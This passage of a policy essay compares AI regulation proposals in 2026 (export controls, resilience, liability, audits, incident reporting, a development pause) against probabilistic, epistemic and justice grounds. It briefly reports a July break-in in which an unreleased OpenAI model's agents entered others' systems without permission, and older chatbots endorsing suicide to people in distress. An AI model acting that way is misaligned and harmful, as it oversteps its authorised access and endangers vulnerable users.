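2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as companies whose tools others might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. That intervention came close to having all three marks.

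Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would also fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, and they work at all because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would need ever stricter controls on which models people could publish and use. The United States tried something similar when it restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

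Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the early internet, software makers got better at fixing flaws and paid people who reported them, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Governments could likewise pay for security tests of hospitals and power grids and require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures would help against any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

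The July incident offers them some support. Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, because the government had made the companies limit what those models could do in cybersecurity, so it used Chinese models instead. But a company can cut off a customer who misuses its private model, and nobody can do that to criminals who have downloaded a model.

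They admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, while a single office can order a company to withdraw a product.

A policy that works whatever the risk is must also work if the risk is high, and some of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might not. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts measures for resilience into four groups. They describe three groups as "no regret" policies, which include research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. The fourth includes open release of models and more competition between developers. They concede that the measures in this group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but cautiously recommend them for now, as long as governments become readier to change course.

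That readiness is sensible, but Emil would have trouble justifying it. If claims about extinction deserve no weight, a government has no reason to keep the option of changing course in case they are true. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects more generally to treating some risks as "speculative" and then putting them last.

CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* applies the wider test. It describes five possible futures for AI, from a market that a few companies dominate to an arms race between the United States and China, and identifies twenty policies that would do well in all of them. The list depends on which futures CFG chose, so someone who thinks CFG left out the worst one will not trust it.

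Resilience also has a limit under any choice of scenarios, because it works by letting people recover and nobody can recover from extinction. Better defences could still make extinction less likely by stopping a pathogen or an attack early. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason, that AI is so unlike earlier technology that defenders can't safely slow down.

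### Limits on use, redress and a say

Judith wants laws for the people AI is already harming. Her first demand is to limit harmful uses, and some limits exist. A Kentucky judge ruled against arrests on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". New laws on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But the European Union has delayed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

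Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk" can be a mistake, because it covers both software that refuses care and software that reads scanned forms. Judith can accept this. She objects to the refusals, so her law should name those rather than insurance as a whole.

She also wants redress, which in practice often means the right to sue. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well but Jalil Richardson's case badly, because a person who says two faces look alike has usually broken no law. Richardson would need a claim against the police who relied on the match, or a law written for people in his position.

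Lawsuits may also prevent harm. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI, simulated conversations between chatbots and 690,853 people in distress. Older models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 or 3 per cent of cases, while current models from leading developers never did. Platformer partly credits a series of lawsuits over users' deaths. The models improved in many other ways over the same period, so the lawsuits may not be the main cause, but the study shows that companies can reduce a present harm quickly.

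Judith's remaining demand is that the people affected have a say. The proposals for advanced models mostly give powers to cabinet secretaries, standards bodies and auditors. Local voters have had more direct influence over data centres, and in November 2026 they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. People refused by an insurer's algorithm don't all live in one town, so instead of a local vote they would need something like seats on the body that decides what auditors look for.

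### Six proposals compared

The table sets six kinds of proposal against the three grounds. Each has a real example, though some are only drafts.

| Proposal and example | Probabilistic ground | Epistemic ground | Justice ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (FRONTIER Act) | For: cheap, and shows when to revise the estimate | For: provides evidence at any level of risk | For, if it covers harms such as wrongful arrests |
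| Outside audits (Senator Maria Cantwell's framework) | For, if they also reduce present harms | For: useful at any level of risk | For, if auditors check for discrimination |
| Liability (CLAIM Act) | For: companies pay when they do damage | For: needs no forecast | For, if the people harmed can sue |
| Limits on releasing models (export controls of June 2026) | Against, until evidence meets the trigger | Against as a lasting rule, though a short delay may help defenders | For, where a release harms people now |
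| A pause in development (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Against: costs too much for so small a risk | Against: restricts people over a risk nobody can measure | Divided |
| Bans on particular uses (arrests on an uncorroborated match) | For, if the harm outweighs the benefit | For: people can document the harm | For, before anything else |

All three grounds support reporting, audits, liability and bans on some uses, with conditions. They lead to different conclusions about limits on releasing models and about a pause.

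The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. At Petra's estimate of one in five million, a pause that removed all extinction risk would save only 1,600 lives in expectation, and delays to new medicines could easily lead to more deaths than that. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, it would save about 30 million, though a long pause might also do a lot of harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use for training, with inspectors tracking AI chips to verify compliance. It concedes that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI would make the limits less effective.

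Judith's allies disagree about a pause. The Chicago Crusader's editors supported the ban, and someone who thinks AI companies are gambling with other people's lives has a reason to support it too. Others would say that a pause takes up lawmakers' time without helping any patient whom an algorithm has refused, because stopping new models would leave the insurer's old one running.

Supporters of incident reporting disagree about what counts as an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report serious incidents and keep the ability to shut their systems down. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents inside "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI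 had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Petra would want to close that gap, since near misses in laboratories are her best evidence. Judith would want a different list of incidents. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, which probably leaves out the software that misidentified Richardson.

Liability has support in both American parties. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the break-in. It asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

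These bills give a concrete example of the trade-off premise. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, so a law aimed mainly at catastrophes could block state rules that protect people now. Trahan, who wrote the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is revising it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If her version passed, states could keep adding protections, and the only remaining trade-off would be some of Congress's time.

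Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto its bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate. In the National Law Review's view, this favours proposals with support from both parties, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both mainly concern the most advanced models. Judith's limits on automated decisions will probably depend for now on the states, beginning with California and Colorado.
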